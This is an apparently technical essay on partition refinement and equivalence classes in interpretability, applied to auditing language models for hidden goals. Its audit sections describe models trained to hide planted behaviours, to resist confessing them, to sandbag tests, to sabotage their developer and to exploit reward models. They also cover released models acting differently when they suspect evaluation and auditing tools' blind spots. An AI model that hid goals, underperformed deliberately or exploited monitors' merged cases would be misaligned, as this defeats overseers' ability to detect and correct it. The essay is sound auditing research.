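Suppose the state is a number from 0 to 1, and each intervention reveals whether that number is at least some threshold. The first round uses a threshold of 1/2, the second adds 1/4 and 3/4, the third adds 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and so on. After *n* rounds there are 2ⁿ classes, or more than a million after 20 rounds. Any two different numbers have one of these fractions between them, so some round will separate them. But after every round, each class contains infinitely many numbers.

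A steering vector can produce such thresholds in a network. If the network outputs "yes" when a neuron's value is at least 1, adding 3/4 to that value reveals whether it was originally at least 1/4.

The same thing can happen with a fixed list of steps. *Minimization of semilinear automata* (2012) gives a machine on which *partition refinement*, the general name for methods like Moore's, never ends. In a simplified version, the state is an integer and there are two steps. Step 0 halves an even number, and step 1 subtracts 1 from an odd number and then halves the result. Using the wrong step makes the machine fail permanently, and the readout is whether it has failed.

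A sequence succeeds if it lists the number's binary digits from right to left. In binary, 5 is 0101 and 13 is 1101. Their last three digits agree, so no three-step test separates them. A four-step test does, because the fourth digit from the right is 0 in 5 and 1 in 13. After *n* rounds, two integers share a class exactly when they leave the same remainder after division by 2ⁿ, so the number of classes doubles every round.

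Knowing the machine's rule can still reveal the final classes. Here, any two different integers differ in some binary digit, so each integer ends up in its own class. For a family of such machines that satisfies a symmetry condition, *Minimization of semilinear automata* finds the smallest equivalent machine by solving arithmetic conditions instead of refining a partition. Without the symmetry condition, machines with integer states can simulate any computer program, and the paper proves that no algorithm can always decide whether such a machine will ever accept. Therefore, no algorithm can always decide whether some test separates a given state from one that never accepts.

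### Readouts that are linear in the state

Refinement can also end even when there are infinitely many classes. Suppose the state *s* is a list of *d* numbers and the readout under intervention *i* is a weighted sum of them plus a constant, *wᵢ* · *s* + *bᵢ*. Two states *s* and *s′* are equivalent when their difference, *u* = *s* − *s′*, satisfies *wᵢ* · *u* = 0 for every intervention in the repertoire.

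The differences that satisfy this form a subspace, which contains everything the repertoire fails to detect. Before any measurement, it has *d* dimensions. A new intervention may give 0 for every difference in the subspace, in which case it splits nothing. Otherwise it removes exactly one dimension. At most *d* additions can therefore split anything. (A readout that consists of several numbers may remove several dimensions at once.)

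For example, let the state be (*x*, *y*, *z*) and let four interventions reveal *x* + *y*, *y* + *z*, *x* − *z* and *x*, in that order. The third intervention splits no classes, because *x* − *z* is the first sum minus the second. The fourth then separates all the remaining states. The pause at the third intervention is another false plateau, but the analyst can recognise it from the weights. The first three interventions supply only two independent lists of weights for three dimensions, so another linear readout could still split the classes.

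Adding a steering vector *v* to both states changes both readouts by *w* · *v*, so the difference between them stays the same and steering reveals no new distinctions here. An edit can reveal new distinctions only if it changes the weights with which the state affects the readout. Setting one neuron to zero does this when the network normally uses the sum of two neurons.

If the steps are linear, Moore's stopping rule works for the undetected subspace as it does for classes. Each round removes at least one dimension until a round removes none, and then no later round will remove any either. At most *d* rounds can therefore shrink the subspace.

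A language model's *logits* are the scores it converts into probabilities for the next token. They are linear in the final layer's activations, so the bound applies if those activations are the state and the analyst makes linear edits to them. Earlier layers affect the logits non-linearly.

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for linear structure in longer stretches of text. They built a matrix with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the prompt and the continuation. A row is therefore a prompt's signature when the interventions consist of adding text.

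The *rank* of a matrix is its number of independent columns, which always equals its number of independent rows. If this matrix had rank *d*, then *d* columns would determine all the others, and at most *d* additions could split a class. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) describes the same property in terms of rows. Every prompt's row is a weighted sum of the rows of the same *d* prompts. Golowich and colleagues prove that a language model has rank at most *d* exactly when it can be reproduced by a simpler model that stores *d* numbers and updates them with a linear map that depends on the latest token and its position.

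The matrices they measured were only approximately low-rank. They used up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, and mostly recorded the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation. The strength of the *i*th dimension fell roughly in proportion to *i* to the power −*α*. If *α* is above 1/2, a fixed number of dimensions keeps the average error below any chosen level as the matrix grows, but if it is below 1/2, the number of dimensions has to grow too. They found a value of about 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, and about 0.374 for an untrained 1-billion-parameter version.

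Golowich and colleagues found linear relationships between prompts using scrambled, meaningless continuations, and these relationships mostly held for real continuations too. This suggests that many additional continuations would reveal little new. They also wrote a target prompt as a weighted combination of other prompts and used the combination to generate 15 tokens. Weights fitted only to the next-token logits predicted the first token well but did significantly worse on later tokens than weights fitted to longer continuations. Agreement on the next token was therefore a poor sign that the classes would stay the same when longer continuations were added.

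An approximate rank also gives little information about rare cases, because its error is an average. If a model behaves strangely after one continuation in 10,000, an approximation can ignore that continuation and add only 1/10,000 of the resulting error to the average. An approximate rank therefore doesn't rule out an unexpected late split, as the exact bound would.

The bound also depends on recording the logits, or probabilities from which the analyst can recover their differences. If the analyst records only whether a linear score passes a threshold, adding interventions may again split the classes endlessly. Every shift of the score creates a new threshold, even though measuring the score once would have separated all its values.

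### Responses with a limited slope

Some responses are non-linear but can't change too quickly. A response has a *Lipschitz bound* of *L* if the readout never changes by more than *L* times the change in the state. If the response to every intervention in the repertoire has this bound, two states closer than the tolerance divided by *L* will never produce readouts that differ by more than the tolerance.

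Suppose the state consists of *d* numbers between 0 and 1, and the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one number. Dividing each number's range into pieces of length tolerance/*L* divides the space into (*L*/tolerance)ᵈ boxes. Two states in the same box can never be separated, so a set of states that are all separated from each other has at most one state per box.

With *L* = 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, this gives 100 pieces per dimension. An analyst could examine the 100 boxes for one number or the 10,000 for two, but not the 10²⁰⁰⁰ for 1,000 numbers.

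This limits how many states the analyst can separate from each other, but any number of additions can each separate a new pair. Suppose the readout is a single number that the first intervention multiplies by 9, the second by 9.9, the third by 9.99, and so on. Each new intervention separates some pairs that were slightly too close before, and this never ends, even though no pair closer than 0.01 will ever separate. Recording how much the distances grow is therefore better than waiting until no new pair crosses the tolerance. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* uses the fact that if a larger repertoire raises no distance by more than *δ*, states that were within *ε* of each other stay within *ε* + *δ*.

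Useful values of *L* are hard to obtain for language models. Standard attention has no overall Lipschitz bound. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the attention layers and limited the weights during training so that a bound would hold. Their 145-million-parameter transformer with a bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. A version that matched the ordinary model's accuracy had a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

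The true sensitivity may be far lower than the bound, which Newhouse and colleagues calculate by combining worst cases for the individual components. The largest activation they observed in that version was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. But a stopping guarantee has to use a proven bound. That bound must also account for the analyst's edits, since multiplying a feature by 15 can make the response up to 15 times as steep. The most likely token has no Lipschitz bound, because it changes abruptly when two scores cross.

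Computers store activations with limited precision, so a real network has finitely many states and refinement must end. But a layer of 4,096 16-bit numbers, each with at most 65,536 values, can have about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ states, and even with 8-bit numbers it can have about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴. The limit of *N* − 1 splits is therefore too large to be useful for a whole layer. It is useful for a sample of 1,000 saved states, where at most 999 added interventions can split a class.

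### New kinds of intervention

Each of these proofs holds only for the kinds of intervention it covers. In the eight-state network with *m* included, Moore's method proved that no sequence of "set *t* to 1" and "set *m* to 0" could produce more than six classes. If the analyst adds the step "copy *n* over *g*", the method gives two classes with no steps, then 10, then 14, and then 14 again.

Other changes can have the same effect, such as a more detailed readout or, in Nixon's example, a probe that tosses a coin.

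The only partition that no new kind of intervention can change is the one with a single state in each class. Arbitrary edits can produce this partition whatever the network has learned, so an analyst who keeps adding kinds of intervention until no further change is possible may learn nothing from the resulting classes.

### A stopping procedure

The analyst can combine these results as follows.

1. State the set of states, the readout, the rule for grouping and the kind of intervention, including how many edits one run may combine.
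2. If every test is a sequence of repeatable steps and it is possible to compare all the states, add tests in full rounds. Stop after the first unchanged round.
3. If the readouts are linear in *d* numbers, count the independent lists of weights and stop when there are *d*. For sequences of linear steps, stop after a round that adds none.
4. Otherwise, save a sample of states and draw interventions at random, with stated probabilities. Stop after a long enough run of draws without a split.
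5. Try some interventions of a new kind. If they split a class, include that kind and start again.

For random draws, "long enough" has a definite value. Let *n* be the number of sampled states, and let *ρ* be the largest acceptable chance that one more draw would split a class. If the true chance is above *ρ*, the probability of *m* draws in a row without a split is at most (1 − *ρ*)ᵐ, which is less than *e* to the power −*ρm*. The analyst could be unlucky at any stage of the refinement, and at most *n* − 1 stages have a class left to split. To keep the total risk of stopping too early down to *β*, the analyst therefore needs

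*m* = ln((*n* − 1)/*β*)/*ρ*.

With 1,000 states, *ρ* = 1% and *β* = 5%, this comes to 991 draws in a row without a split. Each intervention must run on every state, so this final stretch alone takes 991,000 runs. Reducing *ρ* to 0.1% requires about ten times as many runs. The calculation assumes independent draws and noiseless readouts. If the analyst compares readouts with a tolerance, they should also use a grouping rule, such as rounding, under which added interventions can only split classes.

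Full rounds and linear readouts can give a proof that covers every intervention of the stated kind. Random draws give only 95% confidence that the next random intervention has at most a 1% chance of splitting the sampled states. An intervention that is almost never drawn could still separate two of those states, so an analyst who suspects a particular rare condition should test it directly.

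## What the classes can show in an audit for a hidden goal

An auditor looking for a hidden goal wants to know whether a model has the intended goal or another that ordinary use does not reveal. The two kinds of model may fall into the same class under every intervention the auditor can make, as (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) do in the eight-state network when the auditor can't change *m*.

In that network, the goal is one bit of the activations. A trained model's goal, if it has one, is probably in the weights, which are set in training and stay the same from prompt to prompt. The definitions still work if the state includes the weights. The auditor then compares two whole models, and each model's signature lists its readouts for every input and edit in the repertoire.

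Usually the auditor has no copy of the model that is known to have the intended goal, so they have to compare the model with a description of how such a copy would behave. If the description is incomplete, the auditor may mistake a harmless oddity for evidence of a hidden goal, or dismiss real evidence as normal behavior.

### What a difference proves and what a match leaves open

One well-measured difference is enough to show that two models differ, even if thousands of other interventions showed no difference. When two models are in the same class, we know only that the interventions the analyst could make revealed no difference between them.

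The same asymmetry applies to tools that read activations without changing them. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) starts from the principle that an evaluator must give the same verdict on any two things that look identical to it. Let φ(*s*) be a model's activations on input *s*, and let *p* be a probe, meaning any function of those activations. If *p*(φ(*s*₁)) and *p*(φ(*s*₂)) differ, the activations differ. If they are equal, the activations may still differ, unless the probe gives a different value for each distinct set of activations the model can produce.

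A probe that outputs the sum of two neurons merges (2, 1) with (1, 2), because both sum to 3. Most probes reduce thousands of numbers to one or a few, so they merge many different activations.

Adding another monitor doesn't always help an auditor. Mahran proves that a group of monitors can distinguish more cases with an added monitor if and only if the new one separates at least one pair that all the others merge. One of the preprint's examples has twenty worked solutions, one for each combination of a final answer from 0 to 9 and valid or flawed reasoning. A judge who reads only the final answer can sort them into ten classes. A second judge who reads only the reasoning can sort them into two, but together the judges can tell all twenty apart. Another judge who reads only the final answer adds nothing, however detailed the marking scheme.

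*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this problem about a real audit. Most of the models that evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

Mahran's theorem is about monitors without noise. If a monitor's readings vary by chance, running it again can correct an error, but it won't reveal a difference that the monitor always misses.

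### When no auditor can decide

Even an ideal auditor would sometimes have to withhold a verdict. In *Certified Task-Conditioned Active Observability*, Zhang and Xu (2026) study an observer with a finite list of hypotheses about a system. Each hypothesis has a label and predicts how the system will respond to any action. The observer chooses actions, records the responses, and then either names a label or abstains.

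In an audit, the labels could be "intended goal" and "hidden goal". Let *α* be the largest acceptable chance of naming the wrong label and *β* the largest acceptable chance of abstaining. Suppose two hypotheses with different labels produce the same records with the same probabilities, no matter how actions are chosen. Zhang and Xu prove that no observer can then meet both limits if 2*α* + *β* is less than 1.

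1. The records have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, so the verdicts do too.
2. If the model has the intended goal, the verdict "hidden goal" is wrong, so its probability is at most *α*.
3. If the model has the hidden goal, the verdict "intended goal" is wrong, so its probability is also at most *α*.
4. The only other verdict is to abstain, with a probability of at most *β*. The three probabilities add up to 1, so 2*α* + *β* must be at least 1.

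An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of error would therefore have to abstain at least 90% of the time. More time or a cleverer strategy can't change this. The auditor needs an action or a readout that makes the records differ.

Even when the records differ, a small difference can take many runs to detect. Suppose the most informative intervention makes a model with the hidden goal give a suspicious answer 2% of the time, compared with 1% for a model without it. By Zhang and Xu's lower bound, an auditor who never abstains and accepts a 5% chance of error needs an average of at least 850 runs in the worse of the two cases, even if the auditor already knows which intervention to use.

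The experiments used simulated control systems and small random machines, for which a complete list of hypotheses was available. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so an auditor could rule out every hidden goal they had thought of and still miss the real one.

### Why a difference is not yet a goal

Suppose a faulty version of the eight-state network outputs *t* when *m* = 1 and 0 when *m* = 0. The auditor sets *m* to 0. If the user wants a 1, both the faulty network and the network with the hidden goal output 0. If the user wants a 0, the faulty network outputs 0 and the network with the hidden goal outputs 1. A single difference in output can therefore fit either a fault or a hidden goal, and the auditor needs a second request to tell which.

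Even then, the second network might simply have a connection the wrong way round. Saying that a model has a goal means that its actions tend towards the same outcome, and that it finds other means when the usual ones don't work. To test this in a model that seems to promote a company's products, the auditor can forbid it to name the company and see whether it criticises the competitors instead. The auditor should also be able to use a suspected goal to predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet, whereas a fixed habit would appear only in the situations that trigger it.

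A mistake in a benchmark shows how much an innocent difference between models can look like evidence of a hidden goal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours for auditors to find. They then searched 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours they hadn't planted. In 2,240 of the transcripts (20.3%), the model finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message as well. All but five of these transcripts came from models trained with the same method.

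The cause was an error in the training data for that method. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. After Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. Training had produced a large, reproducible difference that was unrelated to any goal.

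An auditor also has to check that the suspected condition really causes the behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) did this in *How to train your model organism* with models they had trained to make biased medical decisions. (A *model organism* is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can test ways of finding it.) One of the models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. Wang and colleagues tested each bias on two sets of cases that differed only in whether the triggering detail was present. A model that gave every patient the favoured diagnosis would score highly on the cases with the detail, and only the cases without it would show that the model had not learned the intended bias.

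If a difference appears only after an internal edit, the auditor should also look for an ordinary input with the same effect, in case the edit produced a state that no input can produce.

### How long a random search has to be

Suppose a fraction *p* of the available interventions would distinguish the hidden goal from the intended one, and the auditor draws interventions at random. Each draw misses with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

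If one intervention in 1,000 distinguishes the goals, a search that draws 1,000 interventions at random has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of finding none that do. Drawing 3,000 reduces that chance to about 5%.

The last column of the table gives the probability that the model has a hidden goal after 1,000 draws without a difference, for an auditor who initially put that probability at 10%. It assumes that a model with the intended goal would never show a difference.

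| Share of interventions that distinguish the goals | Chance that 1,000 draws all miss | Draws needed for a 5% chance of missing | Remaining probability of a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 | Below 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | About 3,000 | 3.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | About 30,000 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 499,500 | 99.8% | About 1.5 million | Just under 10% |

In the last row, only one pair of edits works out of all the possible pairs among 1,000 sites. The auditor would need fewer trials if they tried each pair once instead of drawing pairs at random, but covering 95% of the pairs would still take 474,525 trials.

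Random answers make the search even longer. If the right intervention produces a visible difference in only one run out of five, a share of 1 in 1,000 becomes an effective share of 1 in 5,000. The auditor then needs about 15,000 draws to reduce the chance of missing the difference to 5%.

Nobody knows *p* in a real audit, and it depends on both the model and how the auditor draws the interventions. Suppose a model behaves differently only towards employees of one company, and one ordinary prompt in 10,000 comes from a user who mentions working there. An auditor drawing ordinary prompts at random would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including such a user. If the auditor suspects that employers matter and writes prompts in which one user in 20 mentions working at this company, 59 draws give the same chance.

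A good guess can therefore save far more work than extra computing power. But a search based on guesses gives little evidence about conditions nobody guessed, so it makes sense to keep some draws random. Mahran's guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the evaluator tries every case. Mahran acknowledges in the preprint that this is infeasible and doesn't work out how many tests a partial search would need.

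### Why a stable partition would settle the question

These probabilities would be unnecessary if the partition were stable, meaning that no further intervention of a stated kind could split its classes. If the audited model then shared a class with a model that has the intended goal, no intervention of that kind could reveal a difference between them. If those interventions included everything that can happen to the model in use, a hidden goal could never affect what it does.

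Such a proof requires either full rounds of tests over all the states or readouts that are linear in the state, and audits meet neither condition. An auditor of a language model has a sample of conversations and often only a sample of answers to each. If the model can browse the web or edit files, the websites and files also affect its later behaviour, so they would have to be part of the state. The proof would also need a second model with the intended goal, or an equally complete description of one.

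An auditor could meet the conditions in a limited case, such as linear edits to the final layer. That wouldn't help much, because a hidden goal may already have influenced the computation in earlier layers.

### What blinded audits have found

Since proof is out of reach, researchers have tested how often auditors can find a hidden goal that someone else already knows. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one group trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data.

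Three of the four teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

Access to training data helps by suggesting which differences to look for, much as guessing the right employer does in a random search. It doesn't add any interventions on the model. However, only one team lacked the data. If one of the four teams was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be that team.

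People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes the limits of using people in more detail. In that game, one team of auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The ten models were too few to cover all the strategies that might hide underperformance. With only one team and no way to repeat a blinded audit, the researchers also couldn't estimate how often the methods work. Several methods looked promising after the researchers knew which models were underperforming, but the paper warns that this is not strong evidence that they would have worked in a blinded audit.

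*AuditBench* gives much larger numbers. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, using four training procedures for each. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every answer, while others, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, need a particular context. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could always chat with it. The investigator made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

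| Tool available in addition to chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
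| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools require no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or edit activations helped on some models, but the result depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained those models.

The researchers planted each behaviour with either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that kept the secret or by also penalising confessions. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded most often on models trained with documents and imitation (51.3% of attempts) and least often on those trained with conversations and penalties (22.2%). On this hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

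These results suggest that a single audit that finds no hidden goal is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden goal and would miss it 77.8% of the time, as the average tool did on the hardest models. A negative result then lowers the probability only to 8%. With the best tool's overall miss rate of 42%, the probability falls to 4.5%.

The real effect could be smaller, because this calculation assumes that the auditor never raises a false alarm. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a normal model. With ten guesses, it would have many chances to do so.

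Repeating the audit may not help much either, because an investigator that consistently overlooks a behaviour will probably overlook it again. With chat alone, the investigator found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but it found a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts on one of the easiest models. A different tool can help much more. Adding descriptions of the activations from another trained model raised the number of successes in that second case from one to 14.

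### When a useful tool doesn't help the auditor

A tool's results can contain evidence of a behaviour without helping the investigator find it. To test the tools by themselves, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each one on fixed prompts and gave the results to another language model. This model either had to guess the behaviour or was told it and judged whether the results were strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well in these tests didn't improve the investigator's success rate.

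One reason is that the investigator often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the attempts where text completion was available, the investigator never tried it. This explains why the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts automatically, made such a difference.

Tools can also distract the investigator. With the Petri summaries, it found the tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but its success with the animal-welfare behaviour fell from 60 to 37 because it relied on the summaries and explored less. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

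The investigator also sometimes had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing answers that worked only for the given test cases. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that testing tools in isolation may give a misleading picture of how useful they are in practice.

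An auditor's repertoire can include an intervention that would separate two classes, but the auditor may never make it, or may make it and not recognise the result. The partition that the full repertoire could produce is therefore an upper limit on what an audit will find.

### How far results from planted goals carry over

An audit method's success on planted behaviours may not predict its success on a goal that arose by accident. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of models that were trained differently but showed a planted behaviour equally often. In one pair, both models showed the behaviour 71% of the time, but one had become so damaged that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The *logit lens*, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into predicted words, revealed relevant words more often in the less damaged model.

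Across 19 models, the tool's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. So a tool may look weak because the test models are damaged. It can also look too strong, because narrow training may leave unusually clear traces in the activations. To estimate the miss rate realistically, an auditor needs test models with goals planted through several kinds of training.

Tests of auditing methods also need normal models as controls. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included some. A person working with an automated agent identified three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't accuse either of two harmless ones. The saboteurs hadn't been trained to conceal what they were doing, so this was easier than finding a hidden goal.

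With so few models, the result is compatible with a wide range of error rates. A method that detects only 37% of saboteurs would still find all three about 5% of the time, and one that misclassifies 78% of harmless models as saboteurs would still classify both harmless models correctly about 5% of the time.

### Audits of released models

At least one audit of a commercial model has tried something close to setting *m* to 0. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic describes suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated. The company repeated its automated audits with this intervention, along with tests of deception, sycophancy and harmful behaviour in simulated workplaces.

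According to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the intervention modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic gave two possible explanations, which the intervention couldn't distinguish. The model may be more willing to help with misuse when it doesn't suspect a test, or thinking about tests may be part of how it recognises misuse. If the second explanation is right, the edit removed something the model would still use outside a test.

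The steering may also have been incomplete. Mowshowitz reports that it made the model mention evaluation less often but seems to have had little effect on the model's unspoken awareness of being evaluated. In the toy network, the auditor knows whether *m* is 0, but in a trained model the auditor has to check that the edit made the intended change. Otherwise, a negative result may occur because the edit failed.

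Later cards also use tools that read a model's internals. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 uses them to argue that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. The card also reports that the model doesn't always express its awareness of being evaluated.

Recent models still have this problem. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 and its companion version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicions of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

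Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model in all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it argues instead that the expected harm is low. This distinction is sensible because an auditor has many more chances to find a goal that is always active.

Such conclusions can change. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had increased its uncertainty. Three weeks later, it kept the estimate at "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

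### An audit procedure

The following procedure combines these results.

1. Describe the suspected goal, the conditions under which it would affect behaviour, and what a model with the intended goal would do instead. Decide in advance what will count as a finding.
2. State the repertoire, the readout and how the audit will choose interventions. Check that each internal edit has its intended effect.
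3. Try the procedure on models with planted goals and on normal models, using several kinds of training. The auditors should not know which models are which.
4. Search the audited model. Use the training data and other clues to choose some interventions, and draw others at random with stated probabilities. Include combinations of edits.
5. Repeat every apparent difference on new inputs, and then remove the suspected condition. Look for an ordinary input with the same effect and for a simpler cause, such as an error in the training data.
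6. If the difference survives, test whether it is a goal. Block the model's usual means, and check whether the suspected goal predicts its behaviour on new tasks.
7. If nothing survives, add a monitor that can separate cases the others merge, and repeat the search with it.
8. Report a hidden goal, an unexplained difference, no difference found, or no decision. The last of these is the right verdict if the procedure also failed to find most of the planted goals.

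A negative report should give readers enough information to judge how hard the auditors looked. With invented numbers, it might read:

> The auditors tested whether the model has a hidden goal of promoting its developer's products when it does not expect anyone to check its answers. They drew 3,000 interventions at random from the attached list and found no difference that met the criteria set in advance. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 1,000 interventions drawn this way would produce a detectable difference. In blinded trials, the same procedure detected 14 of 20 planted goals and wrongly flagged 2 of 20 normal models. The audit did not cover simultaneous edits to more than two layers or conversations longer than 20 turns. Within these limits, the auditors found no evidence of this goal, but their results do not rule out a hidden goal.

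The trial results let readers work out how much the audit should change their minds. The procedure clears 30% of the models with a planted goal and 90% of the normal ones. If a reader had put the chance of a hidden goal at 10%, a cleared audit should lower that to about 3.6%, provided that a real goal would be as easy to find as the planted ones.

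## Whether the classes belong to the model or to the analyst

An analyst who can either leave the eight-state network alone or set *m* to 0 finds four classes, one for each combination of *t* and *g*. An analyst who can also copy *n* over *g* while *m* is 0 finds eight. Each result is correct for its set of interventions, but the network uses *g* on its own, while *n* affects the output only because the analyst copied it over *g*. Whether the extra split counts as a discovery about the network depends on what one takes the classes to be.

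### Concepts that depend on the available interactions

Joshi and colleagues hold that concepts are relative to the ways an analyst can interact with a model. The magnet in their example reveals the difference between the two iron filings but doesn't create it. They borrow the term *affordance* from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for an action that an agent and its environment together make possible. A staircase affords climbing to an adult but not to a newborn. Similarly, a direction in a network's activations is meaningful if someone who can change it gets stable, reproducible effects.

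On this view, two descriptions of a network are equivalent if no available interaction can distinguish them, and there is no further fact about which is right. Neither four nor eight is therefore the true number of classes. Joshi and colleagues connect this to structuralism, the view that science gives us knowledge of relations rather than of things in themselves. Cartesian and polar coordinates, for instance, describe the same geometric relations with different numbers.

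They therefore want every interpretability claim to state the quantity being measured, the class of interventions, and the equivalence class, meaning the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. "The network has four concepts" leaves out all three. A better claim would be that, if the analyst can only leave the network alone or set *m* to 0, the output separates states that differ in *t* or *g* and no others. Finding eight classes with a different set of interventions wouldn't contradict that claim.

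In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. They judged that readers could take roughly half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. The result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", so it is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong findings.

Concepts that are relative to a repertoire need not be arbitrary. Once the analyst has fixed the states, the interventions and the readout, the network determines the partition. The analyst cannot choose whether (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) give the same output when *m* is 0. Nixon's uniqueness theorem supports the same point for environments, because a fixed family of probes determines the classes.

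This reply still doesn't help anyone choose between repertoires. One analyst's interventions separate states by *t* and *g*, and another's by *t* and *n*. Each partition consists of four pairs of states, so swapping the labels *g* and *n* turns one into the other. If only structure that survives relabelling matters, we have no reason to prefer the partition that reveals the hidden goal.

*Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* shows that when an analyst may relabel the values in every layer in any reversible way, all that remains of a function on a finite set is the sizes of the groups of inputs that share an output. For example, suppose a function from five inputs to two outputs sends three inputs to one output and two to the other. Relabelling can turn it into any other function that divides the inputs three and two, but not into one that divides them four and one.

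An analyst who wants more than group sizes has to restrict the relabelling. The essay discusses three grounds for doing so: the data, the random values from which training starts, and the training process. In image data, for example, neighbouring pixels have a relationship that arbitrary relabelling would destroy. The essay presents the starting values as the most promising of the three. Some choice of coordinates will always make a network look sparse, with few connections between its parts, but this sparsity isn't a robust finding if a tiny change to the weights would require completely different coordinates.

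### Levels that the system's behaviour picks out

Physicists have a similar problem with gases, which they can describe by the position and velocity of every molecule or by a *macrostate*, a few large-scale quantities such as pressure and volume. Some treat macrostates and their entropy as expressions of human ignorance. Shalizi and Moore (2003), in *What Is a Macrostate?*, object that an ice cube would then melt because someone had become sufficiently ignorant of it. But physicists also successfully describe the same fluid by its overall properties or by its density at each point, whereas purely objective macrostates would restrict them to a single level of description.

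Shalizi and Moore propose that the observer chooses what to measure and predict, and the system then determines the classes. Two histories belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for everything the observer will measure later. This is close to the Myhill-Nerode definition, with probabilities in place of accepting and rejecting. The causal states form the coarsest partition that predicts as well as the full history does, and this partition is unique apart from cases with probability zero.

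The causal states can be finer than the original measurements. If a particle moves at constant velocity, its present position isn't enough to predict the next one, so the observer also needs an earlier position or the velocity. The causal states can also be coarser. The rod-shaped molecules in some liquid crystals are the same when turned end to end, so an observer who records which way each rod points makes a distinction that has no consequences.

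To apply this to the eight-state network, suppose it keeps the same state for many steps while *m* varies at random, and the observer records *m* and the output. A step with *m* = 1 reveals *t*, but the observer still can't tell what will happen when *m* is 0. After both values of *m* have occurred, the observer knows *t* and *g*, and more history wouldn't improve the predictions. This gives four classes, which don't depend on *n* because it never affects an output of the unaltered network.

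But if *m* is always 1, *g* never affects an output either, and only two classes remain. An observer who also measures *n* directly needs eight classes, because the present value of *n* predicts its later values. Shalizi and Moore accept this kind of dependence and conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions", although each question has a definite answer.

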